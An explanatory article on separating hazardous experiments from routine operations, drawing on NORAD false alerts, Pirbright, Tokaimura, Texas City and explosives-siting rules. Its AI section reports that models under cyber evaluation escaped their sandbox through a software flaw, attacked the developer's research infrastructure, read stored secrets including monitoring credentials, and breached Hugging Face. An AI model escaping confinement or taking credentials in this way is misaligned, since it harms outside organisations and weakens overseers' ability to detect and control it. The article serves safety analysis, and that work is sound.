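# Separating hazardous experiments from production operations, in industry and in AI laboratories

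## What is being separated, and from what

Laboratories, factories, military commands and software companies run tests that could do harm if they went wrong, and many run them next to their everyday work. Separating the two means using distance, barriers, duplicate equipment and divided authority so that a failed experiment does not harm the operation beside it, the people who work there or the public. Explosives makers and virus laboratories have long done this. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because they test whether their models can break into computers or help someone make a weapon.

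A false alarm in 1979 shows how an experiment can interfere with an operation. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, was testing new warning software at its underground headquarters in Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test simulated a third world war on an off-line backup system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that on 9 November the simulated attack appeared on the live warning displays, and ten fighter aircraft took off in response. The experiment was the software test, the operation was the missile watch, and the computer system connecting them allowed test data to reach the live side. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, confirms that test data entered the online computers by accident. Nobody established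 exactly how. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

That test involved no explosive or poison, but it still counts as a *hazardous experiment*, meaning a test or trial whose failure could injure people, release something harmful or damage systems outside it. *Production operations* are the routine work an organisation exists to do, such as making vaccine, supplying power, serving users or watching for missiles. *Co-location* means placing an experiment and an operation on the same site, in the same building or on the same computing infrastructure. Shared computing is easy to overlook because two programs on one machine can interfere with each other even when the people running them are in different countries.

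*Protection against Internal Hazards in the Design of Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), treats hazards from other facilities on the same site as internal hazards, in the same class as a burst pipe or a flood inside the plant. The designer therefore has to plan for an experiment at a neighbouring facility as if it were taking place inside the plant.

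### Four routes by which an experiment does harm

The most familiar route is physical. Energy or material, such as a blast wave, a jet of steam, a gas or a virus, leaves the experiment and travels. William Haddon, an American specialist in injury prevention, treated this as a general problem in a 1973 paper. In a passage that Runyan quotes, he described the aim of separation as "the elimination of intersections of energy and susceptible structure". His countermeasures included moving the two apart, in space or in time, and putting a material barrier between them.

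The choice between distance and a barrier depends on whether the hazard weakens as it spreads. Blast and heat do, so a wide enough gap may be all the protection an operation needs, but a virus can multiply wherever it lands. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, escaped from the Pirbright site in Surrey, England. The official review, *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007), gives 12.5 infectious units as the inhaled dose of that strain that infects half of exposed cattle. An infectious unit is the smallest amount that will infect highly susceptible cells in a dish. Laboratories protect against such hazards with *containment*, meaning barriers that keep a hazard inside a defined space when something goes wrong. At Pirbright these included rooms at lower pressure than the air outside, filters on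 the exhaust air and compulsory showers for staff leaving.

Pirbright also illustrates harm through a *shared service*, something both sides depend on, such as a drain, an air duct, a login system or a server that supplies software packages. A publicly funded research institute and a commercial vaccine plant, Merial, shared the site. Each had its own high-containment laboratories, and investigators found no fault in the air handling or filtration at either that could explain the outbreak. But the drains from the two buildings ran into one treatment plant. Spratt judged the drains the most likely source of the outbreak, though he had no proof. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), a news release from Britain's workplace safety regulator, states that live virus could have entered the drains. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event or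 defect defeats several protections at once. The drains were officially part of the containment of both facilities, so neglecting the pipes weakened both. The corresponding form of separation is to give each side its own systems, such as its own drain, power supply or set of user accounts.

A third route of harm, which requires no leak, is data or commands crossing from a test into the live system. NORAD's warning computers processed a false input as they would have processed a true one, and the result appeared at the same time on screens at the Pentagon and at bomber headquarters in Nebraska. Distance did not help, because the communication lines were there to carry warnings a long way quickly. Separate systems are the answer here too, but the standard is stricter, because a second machine gives no protection if it can send a message that the live system accepts as real. The Space Force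 describes the backup used in 1979 as off-line, while GAO describes the testing of that period as testing on the live system. Both descriptions could be fair if the backup remained connected to the live system.

The two sides can also share people and authority. Staff who work on both may carry contamination or passwords across, and a manager responsible for both may have to choose between meeting a delivery date and halting work. Merial's site director was also its lead biological safety officer, and Spratt saw a possible conflict between safety and the company's commercial interests. Separate responsibility means, at a minimum, that whoever gains from the output does not decide alone whether the work is safe. It also means that a named person has *stop authority*, the recognised power to halt an experiment without asking permission.

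Organisations that divide responsibility should still share what they know, however. Merial's director agreed with the reviewers that the plant's waste water probably contained infectious virus. The research institute managed the treatment plant that received this water, but its safety officer did not appear to know that the virus was probably present. Spratt therefore recommended both splitting the director's two roles and holding regular meetings between the two organisations' safety officers.

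Other fields divide the subject differently. A working group of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists physical separation, electrical isolation, functional independence and independence of communication, but not authority. It warns that regulators often define such concepts vaguely or inconsistently. In practice, a safety document may call two systems "separate" when its writer meant only that they are in different rooms.

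Separation in time can replace or supplement some of these measures. Staff clear the area before a test and return afterwards, or the operation shuts down until the experiment is over. This needs little equipment and is fairly easy to check, but it suits only an operation that can pause. A missile watch has to run continuously, so NORAD's communications computers came in a pair, one handling live data and the other running as a backup. Waiting also does little against a hazard that lingers. Spratt cites reports of foot-and-mouth virus surviving for up to 50 days in water and six months in slurry, so an area may still be dangerous weeks after the work has stopped.

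### Why organisations put them together anyway

The most obvious reason to keep the two together is cost. One perimeter fence and one waste treatment plant served both organisations at Pirbright, the only places in the United Kingdom with permission to handle live foot-and-mouth virus. A second site would have needed its own. NORAD eventually got a separate test facility away from its headquarters. It cost $16 million, according to GAO, because it had to do everything that the computers in the mountain did. Expertise is also scarce. Someone who knows how to handle a rare virus, or keep an unusual computer running, is useful to both sides, and few organisations can afford two such people.

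Realistic conditions are harder to provide. A test on a simplified copy may miss the fault that matters, but a more faithful test tends to come closer to the real system. NORAD faced this difficulty again in June 1980, after a different fault produced a new false alert. To find the cause, its staff ran the system in the same configuration as on the day of the failure. This reproduced the error, as they intended, but the error caused a second alert, and bomber crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*).

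Harm can also start on the production side. The research institute at Pirbright mostly handled small amounts of virus inside safety cabinets, while Merial grew the same strain in batches of 6,000 litres. Spratt thought a release from Merial was the more likely explanation, but was not certain. Barriers around only the research laboratory would have contained the smaller quantity of virus. Production can also endanger an experiment directly. For instance, if it overloads a shared power supply, the fans and alarms that keep the experiment safe may stop. An assessment therefore has to cover the hazards that each side poses to the other.

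### Dangerous capability evaluations

In AI the experiment is usually a *dangerous capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model can do something seriously harmful. A raw score does not settle this, because the same answer about a virus might help a trained laboratory team a good deal and a novice with no equipment very little. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington research institute, focuses on how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a specified harm than the actor's existing tools do.

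In a test of a model's hacking ability, for example, the testers place a program with a known weakness inside a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to confine the code that runs in it. Separate software, the *harness*, gives the model its instructions and tools and records what it does. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it in the sandbox and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next command. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model succeeds, gives up or runs out of time. A model that acts through tools over many steps, instead of only answering questions, is called an *agent*.

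Models that serve the public also have *safeguards*, the refusals, filters and monitors that limit what a model will do or is allowed to do. Testers often switch some of them off, because a model that refuses to write an attack program gets the same score as one that can't. The developer then can't tell from the score what would happen if a user got round the refusal or a thief copied the model. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the models' underlying ability in its July 2026 cyber tests. According to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's account, it reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and disabled the classifiers, or automatic filters, that it uses in its public service.

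There is good reason to test a model that is less restrained than the one the public uses. The test model may also be more capable, because developers test models they have not yet released, so the sandbox has to compensate for both differences. Making the test more artificial would reduce the danger, but AI developers then face the same difficulty with realism as NORAD. CSIS points out that safe tests already cannot perfectly reproduce real networks, laboratories or crises, and every further simplification makes the result harder to interpret.

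### Four boundaries of an AI evaluation

Unless an AI evaluation includes laboratory work, it can't release a blast or a germ, so physical distance adds little protection. Data and commands can still cross the boundary, often through a shared service and sometimes with the help of a person whose account works on both sides. Calling an evaluation "isolated" therefore tells readers little unless they know which of four things it is isolated from.

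| Boundary | What lies on the other side | What a crossing looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The public internet | Outside networks and the organisations that use them | The agent sends traffic to an outside machine, directly or through an intermediary |
| Other evaluations | Agents, tasks and records belonging to other tests | Agents exchange messages, or one test alters the files or scores of another |
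| The research environment | The computers that the developer uses for training and evaluation, with their code and passwords | The agent takes control of a machine outside its sandbox or reads stored secrets |
| Deployment systems | The computers, accounts and data through which the developer serves its users | The agent reads users' data or changes the service they receive |

The test of separation from the public internet is *outbound access*, meaning any direct or indirect route by which a confined system can reach other networks. OpenAI states that its test environment in July 2026 gave the models no direct internet access. They got out through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores and supplies software packages. A failure of this separation can also harm another organisation's production operation, as it did in that incident to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

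The research environment is an unusual case because evaluations normally run inside it, so the boundary has to separate the sandbox from the machines around it and the ones it runs on. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the models attacked its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. A breach of this boundary can therefore make later breaches harder to detect.

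A developer may secure one boundary while leaving another open. Two agents with no internet connection can still leave each other messages on a shared disk. A login system that accepts the same password for research and deployment connects those two environments, even if the design diagram shows them as separate. Some evaluations also need a boundary deliberately left open. A test of how well an agent gathers information online has to give it access to at least part of the internet, and its designers must then decide how much more protection the other three boundaries need to provide.

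## Deciding whether an experiment needs to be separated

Separation costs money and most tests are harmless, so regulated industries screen proposed tests before allowing them beside a production operation or on production equipment. Staff answer a fixed set of questions in writing to determine whether a test can go ahead under existing arrangements or needs more analysis, outside approval or a separate location.

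### The US nuclear rule

The US regulation for nuclear reactors, 10 CFR 50.59, is an unusually explicit screen. A company with an operating licence may run some tests on its own authority but must ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about the rest. Whether it must ask depends on the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the company describes its equipment and procedures, the limits they must stay within and the accidents it has analysed.

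Under the rule, published online in the eCFR as *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a test counts as "not described" in that report if staff would use or control equipment either outside the reference bounds of its design bases or in a way inconsistent with the report's analyses or descriptions. Design bases are the functions the equipment must perform and the values, such as a maximum pressure, that its designers worked to. A test on a running reactor, like the one at Chernobyl in 1986, could therefore count even if staff installed nothing and didn't call it an experiment.

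Most licensees follow NEI 96-07, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The guidance divides the work into three steps (NEI 2000). Staff first check whether the rule applies, since a more specific regulation may already govern the change. They then screen the proposal to decide whether it needs a full evaluation. NEI explained in a comment letter that a change needs no full evaluation if it affects no design function, no method of performing or controlling one, and no evaluation demonstrating that the function will work. A test needs none if the safety report already covers it. Staff then fully evaluate the remaining proposals. If they wrongly drop a proposal before that step, the mistake is hard to notice later because nobody goes on to evaluate it. The NRC therefore instructs its inspectors to consider sampling 12 to 25 of these early decisions as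 well as 6 to 12 full evaluations.

A test that would require a change to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, needs a licence amendment in any case. For other tests, staff go through eight criteria. The company must obtain an amendment first if the test would:

1. make an accident already in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
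3. make the consequences of an accident already in the report more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction of safety equipment with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms;
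8. depart from the methods of calculation behind the design bases or the safety analyses.

If there is even one match, the company can't run the test until the NRC grants the amendment. Otherwise, it may run the test without asking the NRC, but it must write down its reasons, keep the test records for five years and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The phrase "more than minimal" leaves a good deal to judgement. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies use a calculation for the two criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* bases the calculation on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or cause a large early release of radioactivity. Companies would also have to preserve safety margins and independent layers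 of protection. The criterion on new types of accident would stay the same, which seems right because a risk model covers only the sequences of failures that its builders put into it. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency hoped to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The rule determines who must approve a test, but not where it should run. Separating a test from production can change the result of the evaluation. For example, if a test would make a backup pump more likely to fail, the company can use a separate pump for the test and evaluate the proposal again.

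### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The US process-safety rule for chemical plants, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires a review, called management of change, before any change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a process, except a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old valve's specification. The employer has to consider the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up.

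This screen is looser than the nuclear one because it has no criteria for referring a proposal to the regulator, so the employer judges its own answers. However, the rule's definition of a process helps in deciding how to treat an experiment located near production equipment. Connected vessels count as a single process, and so do separate vessels close enough for a dangerous chemical in one to become involved in a release from another. A company therefore can't treat a small pilot reactor that meets either condition as a separate process just because it holds only a few kilograms.

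Biological laboratories assess an experiment's risk to choose its containment level. Under the US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and National Institutes of Health, sixth edition, 2020), they first assess how the agent spreads, how little of it can infect someone, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. They then assess the procedure, because large volumes and work that throws droplets into the air raise the risk. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents that cause disease that is often fatal and has no vaccine or treatment. For anthrax bacteria, the manual recommends level 2 for diagnostic quantities and level 3 for production quantities. Research and vaccine production at Pirbright differed in scale in the same way.

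The biological screen leads directly to a form of separation, but nuclear and chemical companies that find a hazard still have to work out which barrier, if any, would address it.

### Tokaimura, 1999

On 30 September 1999, three workers at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction in a tank. The plant's operator, JCO, mostly processed uranium containing less than 5% uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains such a reaction. It also had a small conversion building for special orders, mainly fuel for the experimental reactor Joyo. This building ran for a total of about two months a year, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999).

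The order JCO was filling that September called for uranium enriched to 18.8%. It was JCO's first batch for Joyo in three years, according to World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*. NRC (2000) reviewed the accident for lessons that might apply in the United States, and found that two of the three workers had never run the process. The third had a few months' experience. JCO had recently laid off about a third of its staff and was under time pressure to fill the order.

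A chain reaction sustains itself, or becomes critical, when enough of the neutrons from each split atom split other atoms. Whether this happens depends on the amount of uranium and the shape of its container, since neutrons escape more easily from a narrow vessel than from a wide one. The approved method limited the uranium to 2.4 kg and required workers to pass the solution through a column whose shape prevented criticality.

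JCO abandoned these controls in stages. In November 1996 it changed the written procedure so that workers could dissolve the uranium powder in steel buckets. The manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the change, but the safety division never reviewed it. Company spokesmen later told the media that the company had not sent the procedure to the regulator because it knew the regulator would reject it. In 1999 the workers went beyond the revised procedure and poured the solution from the buckets straight into a precipitation tank, where they could mix the whole lot at once. The tank was 45 cm across, and the water in its cooling jacket reflected neutrons back into the solution.

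They poured four batches on 29 September and three more the next morning. At about 10:35 the tank held some 40 litres of solution. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the official Japanese inquiry, puts the uranium at about 16.6 kg, nearly seven times the limit. The chain reaction continued for about 20 hours, until crews working in turns of two or three minutes stopped it by draining the cooling jacket. Others then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons.

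The inquiry estimated the three workers' doses at 16 to 20, 6 to 10 and 1 to 4.5 gray equivalent, a unit that allows for the greater damage neutrons do. Without treatment, a dose of around 4 gray kills about half of people. The most heavily exposed worker died on 21 December 1999, the second died in April 2000, and the third survived. The local authorities evacuated 161 people living within about 350 metres and advised some 310,000 within 10 km to stay indoors. Little radioactive material escaped, so the public's exposure came mostly from radiation passing through the building's walls. A Japanese research institute estimated that 436 people had received some dose, mostly below 50 millisieverts, which was then the limit for emergency workers.

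The regulator's own screening had failed years earlier. According to the NRC, the licensing review had concluded that no malfunction or other failure could make the uranium go critical. As a result, the building had no criticality alarm and the national plan for nuclear disasters did not cover the plant. The IAEA found that the site's alarm system had no neutron monitors. Nobody measured neutrons at the boundary until after 17:00, more than six hours into the accident, so the authorities had no clear evidence until then that the reaction was continuing.

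JCO regarded the job as production, so a screen whose first question was whether the job was an experiment would have missed it. The US reactor rule doesn't cover fuel plants, but its definition of an experiment would have fitted the job, because the workers were using a tank in a way that the licence excluded. The criterion on new types of accident would also have applied, because the licensing review had ruled out criticality.

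In this case, putting the work in its own building did not separate it enough. The IAEA's count of those exposed included 56 other people on JCO's site and seven construction workers just outside its boundary. The building's exhaust also fed a ventilation system that served other buildings. The Nuclear Safety Commission's committee concluded that companies making special products in small quantities at irregular intervals should have to take special safety measures.

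### A worked example

A hypothetical company makes a solvent in a large hall and wants to run a six-week trial of a new reaction in a 200-litre pilot reactor at one end. The reactor would hold 100 kg of 35% hydrogen peroxide solution. It would share the hall's cooling water and vent header, a pipe that carries vapour from the production tanks to a treatment unit. Nitrogen in the header keeps the oxygen level too low for the vapour to burn.

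The questions below combine the nuclear criteria with those a chemical company would ask.

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site's safety analysis already cover this use of the equipment? | No, it doesn't mention peroxide | Staff continue with the other questions |
| Would an accident already analysed become noticeably more likely or worse? | No, the trial adds 50 kg of solvent to a hall that holds 20 tonnes | No separation on this ground |
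| Could the trial stop production's safety equipment from working? | No, a valve cuts off the trial's cooling water first if pressure falls | The two can share cooling water if staff test the valve |
| Could the trial cause a type of accident that the analysis doesn't cover? | Yes, peroxide could release oxygen into the vent header | The trial needs its own vent |

The last answer means the trial must be separated from production. Rust or another contaminant can break peroxide down into water and oxygen. The solution contains 35 kg of peroxide, which would give off about 16 kg of oxygen, or roughly 12 cubic metres at room temperature. If the header is 60 metres long and 30 cm wide, it holds about 4 cubic metres. Although the trial is small compared with the production line, it could produce enough oxygen to fill the header almost three times, and a spark could then start a flame that travels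 back to the production tanks.

A separate vent removes that route, and the company then has to repeat the questions for the new layout. The reactor might still burst, so the trial may also need a blast wall or a place outside the hall. By contrast, a trial of a different stirring speed, within the range the safety analysis covers, would have passed at the first question.

### Hazards that nobody has thought of

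If nobody at this company had known that rust breaks down peroxide, staff would have answered "no" to the last question in good faith, and the trial would have gone ahead on the shared vent. Screening catches only the hazards that someone has thought of, and the same limit applies when AI developers sort their evaluations by risk. At Tokaimura, the regulator had considered criticality and dismissed it. The Nuclear Safety Commission's chairman thought that unclear responsibilities and incomplete knowledge of the technology were part of the reason nobody had pointed out the danger.

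One reply is that experiments with unknown hazards should be separated by default. The company also asks, for example, whether anyone has measured how the mixture behaves at this scale and with likely contaminants. Staff can answer that even if they haven't thought of a specific hazard, such as an oxygen-filled pipe. If no one has taken these measurements, the company runs the trial away from the hall until someone does.

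Following this default literally would be expensive, because every new experiment involves something unknown and a company would have to separate all of them. The chairman of the Japanese inquiry observed that the accident had happened in a gap between mature and immature technologies, and that some people might want to keep the two apart. The committee didn't recommend this broader separation because it thought the matter needed more study. A narrower default is workable for a single site. It would apply only when staff don't know how much energy or harmful material the experiment could release, or how far either could spread, and it would end once they had the measurements.

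Even a strict default has no effect on work that nobody submits for screening, as happened at JCO. Inspections might have found the unapproved procedure, but according to the NRC, the Japanese regulator had carried out none since 1992, though the IAEA's report mentions one in 1995 that covered only a storage room.

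## Setting a safe distance

The hypothetical solvent company might have to move its peroxide trial out of the production hall in case the reactor bursts. The safe distance depends on how the hazard weakens as it spreads. The pressure from an explosion falls quickly with distance. A cloud of gas or dust thins at a rate that depends on the weather. Radiation from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so someone twice as far away receives a quarter of the dose.

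### The explosives formula

The US armed forces decide where to put explosives using the Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025). Its basic formula is:

D = K × W^(1/3)

D is the distance in feet and W is the weight of explosive in pounds. K depends on how much risk the department accepts at the exposed place. A higher K means a longer distance and a weaker blast there. The formula uses a cube root because the volume the blast expands through grows with the cube of distance. For the same K, eight times as much explosive, such as 8,000 pounds instead of 1,000, needs only twice the distance.

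The distances below are for blast alone. Pressure is in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal, and the damage is to ordinary, unstrengthened buildings.

| Exposed place | K | Distance for 1,000 lb | Distance for 8,000 lb | Blast pressure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring work building, with a barricade | 9 | 90 ft | 180 ft | 12 psi | Near-total destruction, with severe injuries or deaths |
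| Neighbouring work building, no barricade | 18 | 180 ft | 360 ft | 3.5 psi | Damage of about half the replacement cost or more, and possible serious injuries |
| Public road | 24 | 240 ft | 480 ft | 2.3 psi | Damage of about 20% of the replacement cost, and some injuries from debris |
| Inhabited building | 40 | 400 ft | 800 ft | 1.2 psi | Damage of about 5% of the replacement cost, and some injuries from glass and debris |

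For quantities above 250,000 lb, K rises to 30 for roads and 50 for inhabited buildings.

None of these distances prevents all harm. Even at K = 40, a one-foot by two-foot window facing the explosion has an 85% chance of breaking, and larger panes are certain to break. For a window of about ten square feet, the chance does not drop below 1% until about K = 328, which is 3,280 ft for a 1,000 lb charge.

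A barricade, usually a mound of earth or a strong wall, halves the required distance between work buildings because it stops the fast, low fragments that could set off explosives in the next building. It protects the people there much less, since at the shorter distance they face a blast pressure of 12 psi instead of 3.5. The department does not reduce the required distance to public roads and inhabited buildings when there is a barricade.

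The shortest distances apply to people and buildings closely tied to the hazardous work. For example, K = 9 applies to the next step in the same production process, or to a break room that only that line's staff use. Parallel production lines with similar hazards can stand at K = 18, but the department may require the full inhabited-building distance if a line has to survive. It also requires that distance for a main powerhouse and for anything whose interruption would immediately create another hazard. An operation that has to keep running therefore needs more distance from an experiment than its workers' jobs alone would require.

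On an existing site, staff can use the formula in reverse to find the largest charge they may keep. If an unbarricaded work building is 360 ft away, the limit is 8,000 lb. At 180 ft it is 1,000 lb, so halving the distance cuts the permitted charge by seven-eighths. Staff measure in a straight line from the nearest wall of the building that holds the explosive. If one stack could set off another, they add the weights. If both buildings hold explosives, they calculate the required distance from each and use the longer one.

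Tests can require more protection than accidental explosions because staff set off the explosive on purpose. When people need protection from an accidental explosion, the limits are 2.3 psi of blast and fragments with less than 58 foot-pounds (79 joules) of energy. If a test needs shielding, the shielding must contain or stop every fragment.

### When fragments override the formula

Pieces of a shell casing can leave an explosion at thousands of feet per second and kill people well beyond the range of the blast. For charges of 451 to 30,000 lb, the Department of Defense therefore sets a default minimum of 1,250 ft (381 m) to inhabited buildings. This minimum replaces the 400 ft and 800 ft distances in the table. The formula gives 1,250 ft only for charges of about 30,500 lb.

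The gap between the formula's distance and the fragment table's can be proportionally larger for small charges, which many experiments use. For 100 lb of explosive, the formula gives 186 ft to an inhabited building, but the fragment table gives 658 ft.

The fragment minimum for roads and railways depends on traffic. A route carrying between 400 and 10,000 car or rail passengers a day needs 60% of the inhabited-building minimum, or 750 ft for the charges in the table. Busier routes need the full inhabited-building minimum, while quieter ones need only the blast distance.

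The department allows several exceptions. The formula sets the distance for bare explosive in the open, because there is no casing or building to break into fragments. A test or structural analysis can justify a shorter distance. The minimum can fall to 900 ft in sparsely populated places for charges up to 11,400 lb. The minimum also doesn't apply between buildings on a production line or between neighbouring lines, so the workers closest to the explosive get the least protection from fragments.

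Some fragments will travel beyond the minimum distance. The department sets that distance where the density of dangerous fragments falls to one per 600 square feet. A person standing there has roughly a 1% chance of being hit, assuming they present a target of about six square feet.

### The worker 100 metres away

The US Department of Energy, whose sites include nuclear weapons plants and research laboratories, fixes a distance of 100 metres from the point of release and requires an estimate of the dose someone there would receive in an accident. Its standard for nuclear facilities other than reactors, DOE-STD-3009, calls this person the *co-located worker*, meaning someone who works elsewhere on the site and has no part in the hazardous operation. Analysts use the 100-metre distance even if the nearest real co-located worker is further away.

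According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026), analysts first estimate the dose cautiously, without relying on the controls meant to reduce it. If the result is 100 rem (1,000 millisieverts) or more, the facility needs "safety-significant" controls, a formal class of protective equipment and procedures. The analysts then repeat the assessment with the controls in place. For comparison, most of the people exposed at Tokaimura received less than 50 millisieverts.

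Analysts estimate the radiation dose to a person off the site, assuming weather bad enough that the dose would be higher only about 5% of the time. An estimate above 25 rem, the threshold for the public, calls for a stricter class of controls. If the estimate is between 5 and 25 rem, the facility should consider those controls and explain its decision.

Suppose an accident in an experiment would give the co-located worker a dose of 300 rem. Installing a filter that removes 99.9% of the radioactive material would reduce the dose to 0.3 rem. Limiting the experiment to a quarter of the material would reduce it to about 75 rem. The department's first priority is reducing the amount of hazardous material, but the facility then has to enforce that limit as a formal control. At 75 rem, the facility wouldn't automatically need further safety-significant controls, though the department recommends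 a closer look at doses approaching the threshold.

Reducing the quantity helps more with radioactive material than with explosives. Other things being equal, cutting the amount of radioactive material to a quarter cuts the dose at any given point to a quarter, while cutting the amount of explosive to a quarter only reduces the required distance to about 63% of the original.

The facility must make this first estimate at 100 metres, even if its nearest neighbour is 300 metres away. The department allows a longer distance only at existing facilities, and only after the 100-metre estimate has shown that controls are necessary but none is practical. The facility must also show that nobody will move closer, for example by enforcing a rule that keeps other workers out of the area. Without such a rule, someone could later put an office or a temporary cabin in the gap.

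### Texas City, 2005

Temporary buildings had filled such a gap at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol, not running an experiment. The accident is still relevant to co-location because a start-up, like many tests, takes equipment outside its normal operating conditions, and because the people who died had no part in the start-up.

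The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that operators fed liquid into a tower for three hours without removing any. When the liquid in the 170-foot tower stood at 158 feet, the control system showed about 8 feet. Liquid overflowed through relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air, and about 7,600 gallons came out of the top of the stack. The vapour spread over roughly 200,000 square feet. An idling pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited it.

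All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Twelve of the 20 people in one double-width trailer died, as did three people in another. Blunt force killed all of them, probably when parts of the trailers hit them. Protection therefore depended on the building's strength as well as its distance. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) reported that the explosion also heavily damaged a trailer 600 feet away.

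BP had placed the trailers there mainly for convenience. They stood on open ground across the road from a different unit, where contractors were doing a major overhaul. BP had used this ground for trailers for years and had installed utilities for them in 2002. Its policy required a management-of-change review before placing trailers there, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had done no such review for the nine trailers supporting the overhaul. In 2003, BP staff had exchanged emails about whether an explosion could reach such trailers, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had settled the question before the accident.

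BP could have reduced the danger by sending the trailers' occupants away during the start-up, even without moving the trailers. The board listed the failure to remove non-essential people as one of the refinery's safety problems.

After the accident, the board urged the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to set minimum distances between occupied trailers and hazardous areas, as EHS Today reported. API had already published Recommended Practice 752, on buildings at process plants. In 2007 it added Recommended Practice 753 for portable buildings, and the revised 752 now covers permanent ones. Practice 753 bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas and requires a safety analysis for portable buildings, according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists. API's standards aren't binding in themselves, but regulators often use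 them to help judge what is safe, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*.

### Accidents that spread from one unit to another

The explosion at Texas City also damaged 50 storage tanks, and benzene vapour escaped from several of them. Engineers call it a domino effect when one accident sets off another in nearby equipment. The distance from an experiment to the nearest tank may therefore matter as much as the distance to the nearest person.

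*Domino effect in chemical accidents* (Darbra, Palacios and Casal, 2010) covers 225 domino accidents since 1961 in plants, in storage areas and during transport. Storage areas accounted for 35% and process plants for 28%, and 89% of the accidents involved flammable materials. The most common sequences were an explosion followed by a fire (27.6%) and a fire followed by an explosion (27.5%). In another 17.8%, one fire led to another. Checking only the blast distance would therefore miss many of the ways an accident spreads, because a fire can heat a neighbouring tank for hours until it fails.

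Two later studies used similar methods. Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues (2011) compiled 224 domino accidents, and Hemmatian and colleagues (2014) examined 330. The three samples aren't independent evidence, since the 2014 study shares authors with both earlier studies and covers the same period as the first.

These studies can help a company choose which accidents to plan for, but they can't be used to determine how much distance is enough. The samples include only accidents that spread, so they don't show how often accidents stay where they start, or whether wider spacing would have contained the ones that spread. Accident databases also tend to omit small events, particularly in countries that publish few reports. To estimate the benefit of distance, researchers would need comparable accidents that did and didn't spread, with the spacing recorded for each.

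### Moving the experiment or the people

Nuclear laboratories have created distance by putting experiments in empty areas and by putting operators in a separate building. They began using separate buildings after two deaths at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In the first accident, on 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking neutron-reflecting metal bricks by hand around a plutonium core. He dropped the last brick onto the stack, which started a chain reaction, and he died of radiation sickness the following month.

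On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core. He was holding two halves of a beryllium shell apart with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin died nine days later, but the seven other people in the room survived the immediate effects. Both experiments required a person to be within arm's reach of the core when a small slip could start a reaction.

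Los Alamos then stopped doing this work by hand and built machines that brought the parts together by remote control, in buildings about a quarter of a mile from the control room. Moving from one metre to 400 metres away cuts the dose by a factor of 160,000 through the spread of radiation alone, and walls and air reduce it further. One of the machines, a bare uranium assembly called Godiva, produced larger bursts than intended in 1954 and 1957. Both bursts damaged the machine, but nobody was injured.

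In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission chose a desert site in Idaho for its National Reactor Testing Station, where researchers could run tests that nobody would have allowed near a city. From a safe distance, they deliberately destroyed a small reactor, BORAX-I, in 1954 by rapidly withdrawing a control rod, and the explosion was stronger than they had predicted.

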